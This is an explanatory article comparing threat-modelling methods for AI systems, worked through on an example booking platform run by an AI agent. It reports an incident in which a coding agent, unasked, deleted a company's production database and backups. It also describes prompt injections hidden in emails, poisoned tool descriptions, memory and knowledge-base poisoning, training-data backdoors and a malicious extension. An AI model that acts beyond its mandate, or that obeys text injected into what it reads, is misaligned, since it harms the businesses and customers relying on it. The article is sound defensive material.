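# Threat modelling of AI systems from attacker entry points and business impacts together

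## The two perspectives and the example used throughout

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who or what could harm it, how the harm would happen, and what the owner will do about it. Software teams prefer to write one while the system is still a design, because a flaw costs much less to fix before anyone has built on it, and they revise the model as the system changes. The work can be modest. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software developers, suggests a meeting of at least two hours, with most of the first hour spent agreeing on how the system works.

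Most of this work follows four questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, lists them as what a team is working on, what can go wrong, how the team will deal with those problems, and whether it did "a good enough job". *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, by Shostack (2024), one of the fifteen, omits "enough" from the last question.

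Teams usually draw a data flow diagram to establish what they are working on. It shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outside parties that interact with it, and the flows between them. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that the owner trusts to different degrees, such as from the public internet into a company's network. When a request crosses a trust boundary, the system often has to verify who sent it and what the sender is allowed to do. The system may also need to check the data in the request or block the request.

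An asset is something whose loss, exposure or corruption would matter to its owner, such as a database, a password or customers' trust. A threat source is a person, group or accidental cause that could cause harm, so the term is broader than "attacker". The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 by the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a server that may go offline because of a hostile flood of traffic or a malicious administrator, but also because of an honest administrator's mistake, a hardware fault or a power failure. Impact is the size of the resulting harm.

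An entry point is any channel through which someone outside the defender's control can influence the system. OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a wiki page from a software security non-profit, uses an older, narrower definition that covers the places where an attacker could interact with the application. That definition suits login pages and web forms, but it suits AI systems less well because a model may read a web page whose writer has never interacted with the system.

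Teams that want help identifying threats often use STRIDE, a checklist of six threat types that they apply to each part of the data flow diagram. The six are spoofing (a false claim of identity), tampering (unauthorised changes to data), repudiation (denying something one did), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). According to an Infosecurity Magazine article on AI threat modelling, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created STRIDE in 1999, before software took instructions in plain English.

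### Two places to start

A team asking "What can go wrong?" has no natural place to start, and where it starts has a considerable effect on what it finds.

A team that takes the attacker's view starts at the edge of the system and asks where someone could get in and what they could do next. For example, an attacker might get from a customer's login to another customer's account, and from there to the administrator's controls. Microsoft calls this approach "thinking like an attacker" and rates it the most important and most difficult part of threat modelling.

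The business view starts with outcomes the owner could not accept and works back to whatever could cause them. For a hotel, one such outcome might be the loss of next month's reservations. The team would then look for anyone or anything able to delete or alter them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* also recommends this order, in a section headed "Start with assets, not attacks". This advice conflicts less than it seems to with the developers' guide, which also has teams list their assets before looking for threats.

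NIST describes the same split. A "threat-oriented" analysis begins with threat sources and the events they might cause, while an "asset/impact-oriented" one begins with consequences of concern and critical assets. NIST also recognises analyses that begin with known weaknesses and, like the attacker's view, work forwards from a way in to its consequences. All these analyses consider the same factors in a different order, so in principle they could produce the same list of risks. In practice, NIST says, the starting point can bias the results and leave some risks unidentified, and its remedy is to repeat the analysis from a second orientation. This is NIST's judgment rather than an experimental finding, but two incidents from 2026 show the kind of omission it describes.

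PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an AI coding agent deleted the company's live production database and its backups. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when it hit a mismatched credential. Without being told to, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* takes this sequence from the founder, Jer Crane, whose posts are the source for most of what is known about what the agent did. The agent's access token was meant for one limited function but carried broad permissions, as Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains,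 and the backups were on the same volume as the data. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Some rental firms could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars. Techzine described the most recent months of data as not fully recoverable, but ITPro reports that Railway later recovered what the agent had deleted.

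The damage at PocketOS came from an agent that the company itself had put to work, not from an attacker. A team that had listed the ways an outsider could get in would have studied login pages and stolen passwords, and its defences would not have stopped that agent. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), Railway's own account, shows the command that did the damage, a single web request with an access token attached. The team might have worried about a thief getting that token, but its obvious response would have been to hide the token better, which does nothing about an agent that already has it. If the team had started from "our customers lose their reservations", it would have asked what could delete the volume that held them. That question leads to the token's excessive permissions, to a deletion command that took effect at once with no undo, and to the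 backups stored alongside the data.

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October on emails, found by the security company Barracuda, that were designed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant. Hidden text in one invoice email instructed the AI summariser to add a fake action item that changed a vendor's payment details. This is a prompt injection, which is text that a model treats as instructions although it came from someone with no right to instruct the model. An injection is indirect when it arrives inside a document, email or web page, as this one did.

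A finance department that started only from unacceptable outcomes would list "we pay a fraudster" near the top. It would assume the causes were familiar tricks, such as forged invoices and hijacked supplier mailboxes, and would train staff to be suspicious of emails from strangers. It would probably never consider the summariser, which holds no money and cannot make payments. Yet employees receive the summariser's output as a to-do item from a company tool and do not see the stranger who wrote the source text. A team that examined every place where outside text enters the company would have reached the summariser early and had to ask who could write to it.

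The Threat Modeling Manifesto calls both mistakes the "tendency to overfocus" and warns against paying too much attention to adversaries, assets or techniques. It also states that no single representation of a system is ideal, and that additional ones may reveal different problems.

### Why AI systems widen the gap

All of this applied to ordinary software, where experienced teams often managed with one perspective and a good checklist, but that is harder with AI systems.

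One reason is that ordinary text can carry instructions. Conventional software treats outside input as data, but a language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. Security practitioners often compare prompt injection, which exploits this weakness, to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form. The standard fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. According to the Infosecurity Magazine article, prompt injection has no such fix because it exploits what the model is designed to do, and it is unlikely to be fully preventable. The list of entry points therefore has to include everything the model reads. A team tracing a bad payment backwards will look at the accounting software and the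 people with access to it, but may never consider that a sentence in an attachment could be the cause.

An agent is a model that can act as well as write. It chooses a tool, such as a command line or an email account, reads the result and chooses again, using whatever access its owner has given it. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, compare injected text to injected code, which runs with all the capabilities of the program it enters. In older systems, an analyst could judge the danger of a channel partly by its type, and a complaints inbox was a minor concern next to an administrator's login. Once an agent reads the complaints, a message in that inbox could reach anything the agent can reach. To judge how much each entry point matters, a team therefore needs the business view, which shows what the agent can reach and what the owner would lose.

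Harm can also occur without an attacker, as PocketOS found. Generative models are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and a task that succeeded once may later fail. Microsoft wants threat models to cover such accidents as well as human errors, such as users mistaking a model's guess for expert judgment. In most cases, seriously corrupting a company's records used to require someone hostile. Van hamme and colleagues argue that normal use can be enough when an agent can run commands by itself, and they want analysts to assess accidental threat sources as rigorously as adversaries. A list of only attacker entry points would omit these accidental sources.

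Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, a shorter piece of guidance, adds that failures in AI systems often occur where components connect rather than inside any one of them. Both perspectives can miss these connections. For example, the connection between an email reader and a database is neither an entry point nor a harm, so it will appear on neither list until someone traces the route from an entry point to a harm.

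### The booking platform and its agent

Van hamme and colleagues developed their method on a deployment small enough to remember in full. The deployment is modelled rather than taken from a real company, with features based on the documented capabilities and default settings of OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent that people run on their own machines.

A solo developer runs an online booking platform and sells it to other businesses as a web service. One PostgreSQL database holds the only authoritative copy of the customer data, bookings and invoices. The website, a background program that processes payments and a reporting dashboard all use this database. To save time, the developer has installed OpenClaw on a personal workstation and sends it instructions through Telegram. Typical requests are to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or put a fix on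 the test server.

| Part of the deployment | What it does or holds |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The central OpenClaw process; passes everything between the messaging channels, the language model and the tools |
| Language model | Anthropic's Claude, which OpenClaw reaches with an API key (a secret code that identifies the account) kept on the workstation |
| Telegram | The developer's main channel for instructing the agent and getting answers |
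| Email plugin | A community-made extension that reads customer-support email and sends replies on the developer's behalf |
| Shell tool | Runs commands on the workstation, including queries to the production database |
| Browser tool | Opens and operates web pages automatically |
| File tools | Read, write and edit files |
| Message tool | Sends messages across the connected channels |
| Long-term memory | Keeps information that the agent can search and retrieve later |
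| Workspace folder | The product's source code, deployment scripts and configuration, and a file with the database credentials and the API keys for outside services |

The agent reaches the database by writing a query, which the shell tool runs through the same command-line program a human administrator might use. The agent has no separate, restricted route, and it can change records as well as read them.

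In a routine support job, a customer might write to say that a booking has disappeared. The email plugin collects the message and the gateway passes it to Claude, which requests a database query. The shell tool runs the query, the gateway returns the result to the model, and the model either requests another step or drafts an answer, which the message tool sends to the customer. The agent doesn't wait for a person to confirm its tool calls, so the developer may be doing something else the whole time.

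OpenClaw can run its shell and file tools in a sandbox, a container that limits what a command can access on the rest of the machine. The browser and message tools would still run outside it, on the gateway's host machine. In this deployment, the developer has left the sandbox off, which is the default.

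## Choosing a method that uses both perspectives

The developer of the booking platform could follow NIST's remedy literally and analyse the system twice, once from the entry points and once from the harms. Several published methods save part of that work by combining both perspectives in one procedure. These methods are hard to search for because they have no agreed collective name. *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods by Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues (2018), describes one of them, PASTA, as risk-centric, with an attacker-centric perspective and an asset-centric output. The creators of newer methods for AI systems prefer "asset-centric" or "impact-driven". The word "hybrid" does not reliably identify them either. The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2018, combines a process for writing security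 requirements with two brainstorming exercises that deal mostly with attackers.

The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" are confusing because people use them in opposite senses. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) call an analysis top-down when the defender takes a known attack and works out whether it would succeed against the product. They call their own method, which starts with assets, bottom-up. An attack tree is a diagram with a harm at the root, usually drawn at the top, and AND and OR branches that break it down into the steps that would cause it. Anyone used to these diagrams would expect "top-down" to mean starting from the harm. A team reading about a new method should ignore both terms and check what the analysis starts from.

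### Two older methods that begin with the business

PASTA stands for Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis. Tony UcedaVélez developed it in 2012 and later set it out in a book with Marco Morana. According to O'Reilly's description, the book applies the method to web applications that hold confidential customer data. Shevchenko and colleagues list the activities in its seven stages:

1. Define the objectives. The team records the business objectives, the security and compliance requirements, and what a failure would do to the business.
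2. Define the technical scope, meaning the system's boundaries and the infrastructure and software it depends on.
3. Decompose the application. The team lists entry points, users and assets, and draws a data flow diagram with trust boundaries.
4. Analyse the threats, using attack scenarios, past security events and reports about current attackers.
5. Analyse vulnerabilities by matching the threats to known weaknesses and design flaws.
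6. Model the attacks, mainly with attack trees.
7. Analyse risk and impact. The team estimates the damage to the business, chooses countermeasures and works out how much risk would remain.

PASTA starts with the business, moves to the attacker's view in stage 3 and returns to the business in stage 7. For the booking platform, the developer would note in stage 1 that corrupted bookings would hurt every customer. They would then list the support mailbox as an entry point in stage 3 and use an attack tree in stage 6 to check whether an email could lead to corrupted bookings.

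Teams that already use Microsoft's approach will recognise the middle of this procedure. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a teaching chapter from the University of Wisconsin, matches stage 3 to Microsoft's step of drawing an application diagram and stage 4 to its step of identifying threats. The chapter gives no Microsoft equivalent for stages 6 and 7, where the team links threats to vulnerabilities and then to business risk.

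The Wisconsin chapter also points out that stage 4 of PASTA emphasises attacks that someone has already carried out, so the team deals with proven dangers but may miss threats that arise from its system's unusual design. Analysts can look for those threats, but the method does not prompt them to. This weakness matters more for AI agents, because much of the danger comes from the particular tools that an owner has connected. The booking developer could not learn from a list of past attacks that a support email can lead to a query on this particular database. Stage 5 involves examining code and running penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, so a team whose system is still a design can complete only part of it.

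PASTA also takes a lot of work. Shevchenko and colleagues call it laborious, though well documented. VerSprite's *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*, from the firm of PASTA's co-creator, gives a fuller idea of the load. Experienced teams bring in outside material at nearly every stage:

- a business impact analysis of the kind used in continuity planning
- current architecture documents
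- MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that attackers have used against computer systems
- data on which vulnerabilities attackers actually exploit, since fewer than 5 percent of published ones have a confirmed case
- attack trees that testers have tried out on the system
- a quantitative model of risk

VerSprite concedes that a small security team is unlikely to do all this for every system, and that PASTA's documentation defines no minimum version. The admission is somewhat more credible because the firm has an interest in promoting PASTA. VerSprite also has no data on whether the full version produces better results than a lighter one.

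OCTAVE Allegro is older and focuses more on the organisation than on its software. The Software Engineering Institute (2007) designed it as a lighter version of OCTAVE, which it had developed to help the US Defense Department comply with health privacy law and first published in 1999. Allegro has eight steps. The organisation first decides what would count as a low, medium or high impact on its reputation, finances, productivity, safety and legal position, and ranks those areas by importance. It then chooses an information asset, such as customer records, and writes down how that asset needs protecting.

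In the third step, the team lists every "container" in which the information is stored, moved or processed. A container can be a database, a sheet of paper or a person who knows the information, and may belong to a supplier or to a supplier's own supplier. In steps 4 and 5, the team notes its immediate worries about these containers and uses questionnaires to find further threats. The team first considers the attacker's view in these two steps, which also cover accidents, faulty equipment and natural disasters. It then records the consequences, scores the risks and decides what to do about them.

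Listing containers works well on an AI system. The booking developer would begin with the PostgreSQL database, but customer records can also pass through Claude, the Telegram chat and the agent's long-term memory. The developer would list all three even without knowing anything about attacks on AI. The questionnaires would help less after that, because they date from 2007 and would not prompt the developer to ask whether a customer's email could give Claude instructions. To identify that kind of threat, the developer would need a threat catalogue (a published list of known attacks or weaknesses) that covers AI.

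Allegro's time and staffing needs are unusually clear. The Software Engineering Institute has seen teams of one to seven people use it. A team's first assessment of a single asset can take up to several days, and the team must repeat most of the steps for each further asset. Training takes about a day and a half, compared with three days for the earlier OCTAVE methods. Allegro also drops the requirement to run vulnerability-scanning tools, because many users found that they lost momentum while scanning and learned little that they could not learn by thinking through scenarios. Allegro was an attempt to fix problems like those that Shevchenko and colleagues criticise in the older three-phase version of OCTAVE, which they say takes too much time and has large, vague documentation.

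### Methods built around the parts of an AI system

*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a free web tool that can supply some of the knowledge of AI attacks that the older methods lack. The accompanying method has seven steps. The user first describes the system's purpose and chooses a key asset and the property that matters most, such as the confidentiality of customer data. The user then draws the architecture with a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The drawing should cover the model's whole life, including the collection of its training data, even if a supplier did that work out of the user's sight.

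In the third step, the tool reads the assets from the drawing. It then looks up threats to them in a knowledge graph, which is a database of linked facts. This one connects types of asset, stages in a system's life and known attacks. The researchers built it from three catalogues: the OWASP AI Exchange, MITRE ATLAS (which covers attacks on AI systems) and one from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the fifth step, the user selects the relevant threats from those suggested, and in the sixth the tool suggests countermeasures. A software design team can stop there, but a team assessing risk goes on to a seventh step, in which it links the remaining threats to business impacts, such as fines or lost customers, and simulates the likely losses.

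The business perspective therefore comes in at the start and the end, as in PASTA, but the choice at the start is much narrower. For example, when a legal advice company chose the confidentiality of customer data as the goal, the tool displayed only four of the ten assets it had found. A booking developer who made the same choice would have less reason to look at threats that corrupt bookings, and should repeat the exercise with integrity (the correctness of the data) as the goal.

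Von der Assen and colleagues tested ThreatFinderAI on the design of a healthcare platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. Four experts in security and data science first modelled the platform without the tool and found 44 threats. The knowledge graph contained 96, including all 44. Seven people who reported no cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and modelled the same platform with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven had found every relevant threat. Two of the four had degrees in data science and one in software systems, but the fourth was a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI. Participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of about 62.

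This is a promising result for a tool aimed at people without security training, but the task was easier than ordinary threat modelling because the tool's suggestions already included every threat the experts had found. Participants still had to discard the less relevant suggestions, and the researchers do not report how many of these each person kept. The experiment also had no comparison group working without the tool, so the tool's contribution cannot be measured.

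ThreatFinderAI's users may draw a supplier's training process, but they usually cannot inspect it. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, who work at Intel, designed their method partly for that situation. They divide the assets of an AI system into eight types:

- inputs, including earlier conversation and the results of tool calls
- outputs
- details or explanations of outputs, such as confidence scores
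- datasets
- model parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training
- hyperparameters, the settings for the model's design, data and training
- the criteria for validating or monitoring the model
- the results of that validation or monitoring

For each asset, the team records what an attacker could do to it. Security analysts normally use three broad categories: confidentiality, integrity and availability (whether people can use something when they need it). Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues divide the first two into four degrees of reading and four degrees of writing. One of these, "contribute", means adding data to an asset without being able to read the rest of it. They consider it especially damaging for AI because it makes prompt injection possible. For example, a customer who emails the booking platform can add text to Claude's input without being able to see the developer's instructions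 or anyone else's messages.

The team compares the resulting map with a knowledge base of attacks, each listed with the minimum powers an attacker would need. In a backdoor attack, for example, the attacker trains a model to make a chosen error whenever a hidden pattern appears. To do this, the attacker must be able to contribute to the training data and, later, to make limited changes to the model's inputs. If the map contains both powers, or stronger ones, the attack is possible. If either is missing, the team rules the attack out and records why. The team can check newly published attacks against the same map without analysing the whole system again.

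For components that the team cannot inspect, the map contains assumptions about what an attacker might have done before the components arrived. The team must justify each assumption, perhaps with records of the component's origin, the supplier's reputation, or how much the component has been used and studied. Without such reasons, a team could only trust everything or assume the worst. The booking developer might assume that outsiders could not alter Claude's parameters at Anthropic, but that some of them could have put text on web pages used for training. The community-made email plugin would need stricter assumptions unless the developer found good evidence about who maintains it.

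Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues applied the method to an enterprise system for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a company's documents and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. The assets they listed were the source documents, the database that holds a searchable version of them, the users' questions, the language model and its answers. They considered attackers who could read the database, alter it or only add new entries. They judged the database and the documents well protected, but thought that a carefully written prompt might get past the filter around the language model. They therefore recommended concentrating on the filter instead of adding protection everywhere. This brief account illustrates the procedure but does not test it, because it does not compare the findings with those of another method.

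The method also leaves out business impacts, which are half of what the booking developer needs. Its assets are technical parts of an AI system, so starting from them is not the same as starting from unacceptable outcomes. Its final steps identify possible attacks and mitigations but don't assess how an attack would harm the business. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their approach with attack-first analysis, but that would not cover the owner's losses either. A team using the method has to add its own list of business harms.

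### Harm from those who have permission

Several of the methods above could treat harm done with valid access, as at PocketOS, as a side issue. Beyer (2026), in *TRACE*, makes it central. Beyer works at Oak Security and developed the method on Web3 systems, which run on blockchains and often require several people to approve a transaction. TRACE takes its name from the five kinds of object in its model:

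- Threat actors are people or organisations able to affect the system, including insiders and suppliers.
- Roles are positions that carry power, such as administrator.
- Assets include money, data, passwords and control over live systems.
- Critical invariants are properties that must remain true. The booking platform might have the invariant that nobody cancels a paid booking without the developer's approval.
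- Edges are places where trust, value, data or control crosses from one domain to another, including trust boundaries.

Beyer distinguishes authorisation, which is a permission check on one action, from authority, which is everything that someone in a given role can bring about. A team that checks only authorisation asks whether someone could do something forbidden. A team asking that at PocketOS would have missed the problem, because the token permitted the deletion. Beyer would have the team ask "what can this actor cause?", and the answer would have included losing the database.

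The work has seven phases: the team sets the scope and gathers sources, extracts material from them, builds the model of five objects, finds and ranks threats with STRIDE, draws attack trees for the most serious threats, looks for ways people could collude, and writes an improvement plan. A senior reviewer must approve the results of every phase except extraction. Both perspectives are present from the third phase, because actors and edges describe where threats could come from, while assets and invariants describe what the organisation needs to protect. The ranking of threats depends partly on which invariants each threat would break.

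TRACE also has rules for using language models in the analysis. A language model may read source documents, extract possible assets and roles, check for gaps, suggest threats and draft branches of attack trees. Beyer treats this output as "candidate analysis" until a person has reviewed it. Human reviewers must decide on the final invariants, the severity ratings, any conclusions about collusion, whether an attack would work and what to recommend. Every object in the threat model needs a link to a source or a label marking it as an inference. If nobody can trace a claim, the team deletes it, rewrites it as an assumption or records it as an open question.

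Beyer wants to prevent errors such as confident statements drawn from incomplete documents, generic threat lists, and elegant attack trees that describe impossible attacks. The paper has no figures on how often models make these errors, and the division of labour may need revising as models improve. The rule about tracing claims should remain useful for longer, because it also helps reviewers check human work. It does not depend on the rest of TRACE, so a team using another method could adopt it unchanged.

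There is little evidence so far on how well TRACE works. Beyer says that the method is based on professional practice, not a controlled study, that it takes more effort than a quick use of STRIDE, and that two analysts could still give the same threat different severity ratings. TRACE also depends on access to staff and internal procedures. Beyer compares it with nine established methods or groups of methods and gives it top marks for every feature assessed. This is weak evidence of quality, because Beyer chose the features to expose weaknesses in the older methods that TRACE was built to address.

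### MATRA and its published case

MATRA, the method behind the booking platform example, takes its impact-first order of work and its classification of threat sources from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30). Van hamme and colleagues added attack trees that connect each impact to the tools and channels of a particular AI system.

MATRA has four stages. In the first, system analysis, the team collects design documents, source code and settings, draws a data flow diagram and identifies the assets. In the second, impact assessment, the team selects the threat sources that have a plausible motive and a way to reach the system, then asks the owner how the business would be affected if each source compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. The team turns the answers into impact scenarios, each a named harm to a named asset, such as customer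 records copied out of the production database.

The team takes the attacker's view in the third stage, when it builds an attack tree for each impact scenario. The branches end in attack vectors, which are concrete uses of an attack technique in this system, such as instructions hidden in a support email. The team finds these vectors by reading threat catalogues alongside the data flow diagram. In the fourth stage, it rates the likelihood of each vector and combines the ratings with the impact to produce a level of risk.

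The following sections use MATRA's order because Van hamme and colleagues published their worked case in full, from the list of assets and the owner's impact ratings to the attack trees and the effect of particular defences. Readers can therefore check each decision. The other AI methods cannot be checked as closely because Beyer's paper has no worked case, the RAG example is short, and the legal advice company did not let von der Assen and colleagues publish its architecture.

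MATRA needs two additions. It has no separate list of entry points, so the team could miss a channel that plays no part in any of the chosen harms. To prevent this, the team can list the entry points from the data flow diagram before considering harms, then check the two lists against each other at the end.

Being easy to check does not make a method effective, and the evidence for MATRA consists of one case study by the people who created it. The study does not compare MATRA's findings with those of another method or report how long the work took. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their own:

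- An attack tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted.
- The likelihood ratings rely on expert judgement, although coarse scales and a written rating for each item make them easier to review.
- The scoring may understate the risk when several moderately likely paths interact.
- The case has one agent, so it says nothing about how an attack might spread between agents.
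- The assessment leaves out threats specific to privacy, which need a method of their own.

They also point out that when someone discovers a new attack technique, the tree structure lets the team see which harms the technique affects and update only those trees.

### Matching the method to the team

| Method | Starting point | Where the other perspective enters | Result | Main cost or weakness |
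|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Business objectives and compliance requirements | Entry points in stage 3 and threats in stage 4 | Scored threats, countermeasures and remaining risk | Heavy workload, with no defined minimum version |
| OCTAVE Allegro | Impact criteria, then one information asset | Threats to each container in steps 4 and 5 | Scored risks and a mitigation plan for the asset | Up to several days for a first asset; questionnaires predate language models |
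| ThreatFinderAI | One key asset and one security property | Catalogued threats in step 4; business impacts in step 7 | Threats, countermeasures and estimated losses | Users must sort relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones |
| Asset-centric method of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues | Technical assets of the AI system | Known attacks in the second phase; no business-impact step | Possible attacks, with reasons for ruling others out | The team must add the business harms |
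| TRACE | A model of actors, roles, assets, invariants and edges | Both perspectives from phase 3 | Ranked threats, attack trees and a plan of improvements | Needs senior reviewers and access to staff |
| MATRA | Assets and the business impact of losing them | Attack trees in stage 3 | Rated harms, with the attacks that could cause them | One case study; ratings rely on expert judgement |

For a small team, MATRA is the most practical choice. The booking developer could begin with one diagram, a list of assets and a three-grade impact scale, and would have a complete example to follow. ThreatFinderAI is free and could suggest threats at the attack-tree stage, but its 2024 paper describes a tool for AI systems in general, so anyone analysing an agent should also consult newer catalogues that cover agents. Full PASTA would be too much work for one person. TRACE's approval steps would lose most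 of their value if the developer were both analyst and senior reviewer, but writing down a few invariants would still be worthwhile.

A regulated firm with security staff has better reasons to choose PASTA. Its first stage brings in legal and industry requirements, such as the EU's data protection law or the payment card industry's security standard, and its last stage gives managers an account of the remaining risk. Such a firm usually already has lists of its assets and compliance duties, and VerSprite advises starting from those documents. OCTAVE Allegro is a sensible alternative when several departments need to assess their own information, because they can all use the same impact criteria and compare the results. The Software Engineering Institute also designed it with compliance in mind. With either method, the firm should add a catalogue of AI attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS, when it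 looks for threats.

A team that buys its model can use MATRA or PASTA as its main method and borrow the written assumptions from Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues. For each component that it cannot inspect, the team should record what an attacker could have done before delivery, why it believes the attacker could have done no more, and when it last checked those reasons. It should review the entry whenever the supplier releases a new version. The booking developer would need entries for both Claude and the email plugin. The plugin deserves attention first, because it reads messages from strangers and the developer probably knows much less about who made it.

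## Listing the points where an attacker can get in

The data flow diagram from MATRA's first stage already shows the booking developer most of the entry points. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), published for people who write the web standards organisation's specifications, calls for a diagram of the components and data flows, along with a dictionary describing each one. The dictionary is useful because an arrow labelled "email" could stand for messages from two colleagues or from anyone in the world.

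The team follows each arrow and marks every flow that crosses a trust boundary. In the booking deployment, a support email crosses one when the email plugin collects it, because a stranger wrote the message and the agent may act on it. If a language model draws the diagram, the team should check that it includes trust boundaries, since the model may leave them out. In *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to software that uses language models, Shostack (2026) recalls a student who called one such diagram "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries.

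The team should follow each data flow in both directions. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft maintained by the agent's community, has a table of six data flows. The table includes the agent's requests to web pages and its calls to tools, but not the pages and tool results that come back, which an attacker might have written. It also omits memory and the model provider. The document does place a trust boundary around fetched pages and emails elsewhere, but a developer who worked only from the table would miss it.

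The diagram should also show the system as its owner runs it. OpenClaw's threat model labels the sandbox as the default, but Van hamme and colleagues describe it as off by default. The developer has to check the settings on the workstation to know whether it is on.

### Channels that a diagram tends to omit

Data flow diagrams come from ordinary software, where a team could usually treat stored data and installed components as trusted parts of the system. For an AI system, the team should also check retrieved documents, tool results, memory, messages from other agents, training data, extensions and the model supplier, even if the diagram omits them.

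A model reads some of this material during a job. If software retrieves documents for the model, anyone who can add a document can put text in front of it. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called AgentPoison that succeeded in 62.6 percent of attempts after the attackers had altered less than 1 percent of a knowledge base. Tool results carry the same risk, and so do the descriptions of what each tool is for. Researchers planted instructions in tool descriptions from 45 real servers, with success rates of up to 72.8 percent. When several agents share a job, one agent's output is another's input, so a malicious instruction can copy itself from agent to agent.

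An attacker can get in through an agent's memory, because text stored during one job can be used in later ones. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, investigated OpenClaw in February and found that the agent stores text from web pages, the user's commands and the output of extensions in the same way, with no trust levels or expiry date. A line from a stranger's email could therefore reappear weeks later and look like one of the developer's own notes. The stranger would not need direct access to the memory. In an attack called MINJA, which Shahriar and colleagues also describe, ordinary queries were enough to make an agent store malicious records.

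Other channels affect the agent before the job begins. According to research that Shostack cites, about 250 planted documents can teach a model to respond in a chosen way to a chosen phrase, and the number is similar for models of very different sizes. A business that calls someone else's model cannot clean the training data, but it can consider the risk when choosing a model. The supplier can also change the agent's behaviour by releasing a new version of the model, even if nothing changes on the owner's machine.

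Extensions may contain code as well as text that the model reads. MITRE describes a demonstration where security researchers hid a malicious prompt in a skill, which is OpenClaw's name for a downloadable extension. They also exploited flaws in the skill marketplace's API to make the skill look trustworthy, and its download count passed 4,000 within an hour. The marketplace now scans skills and requires publishers to have a GitHub account at least 14 days old. However, according to OpenClaw, no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's privileges.

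### What to record about each entry point

For each entry point, the team should record who can write to it, how much skill that takes, and whether the content reaches the model as text.

Each entry in the list should name people rather than a component. An email plugin, for example, needs separate entries for the customers who write the messages and the volunteer who maintains the code. If text passes through several places, the team should trace it back to whoever wrote it.

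A scale of low, moderate and high is enough to rate the skill an attacker needs at each entry point. Van hamme and colleagues think a malicious customer needs no technical skill beyond writing a convincing message with embedded instructions, so support email rates low. Breaking into a supplier's servers rates high. These ratings can go out of date quickly, because an attack that took an expert weeks to find may take a novice minutes to repeat once someone publishes the steps.

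Any text that reaches the model could contain a prompt injection, but content that never reaches the model can still do harm. Extension code, for example, runs directly on the machine, so the developer would need to check it for conventional flaws as well as hidden prompts.

Conventional threat models describe an attacker's access, such as a position on the network, a login or a level of privilege. OWASP's older procedure, for instance, has the team record "trust levels", the access rights that the application grants to each outside party. Such threat models have no good place to record who can change the material that shapes an AI model's behaviour. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that threat models should also list an adversary's "influence capabilities". They explain the term through examples instead of a formal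 definition, but in effect it means the ways an adversary can change that material, such as publishing a web page, commenting on a support ticket, adding to the training data or altering the scene in front of a camera.

The main example is an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company's analysts. The attacker has no password and no access to the model or its instructions. However, the alerts contain text that the attacker chose, such as a file name, a web address or an email header, and the attacker could use that text to instruct the assistant to treat the incident as harmless. A threat model that recorded only access would miss this attacker's ability to write directly into the evidence that the assistant judges. The example is hypothetical and has no test results, so it illustrates the concept but does not show how often such an attack would work.

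Allahbakhsh and colleagues also require that the route be feasible for the adversary in question. An analyst can reasonably assume that an attacker changes a model's parameters only if that attacker could have gained access to where they are stored. If the agent routinely browses the web, a malicious web page is a fair assumption. This rule keeps attackers who can do anything off the list.

### Choosing the threat sources

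The team also needs a list of who or what might use these channels. Van hamme and colleagues adapt theirs from NIST. It names four kinds of adversary: individuals (outsiders, insiders and insiders with special privileges), groups, organisations (competitors, suppliers, partners and customers) and nation-states. It also includes accidental sources, such as user errors and failures of automated processes.

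An adversary stays on the list if it has a credible motive and a workable way to reach the system. A foreign intelligence service could email the booking platform, but it has no obvious reason to attack a small booking business. The developer would have to reconsider if an embassy became a customer. A resentful employee might have both motive and access, but a solo developer has no employees. A brief note of the reason for each exclusion helps the developer see when to revisit it.

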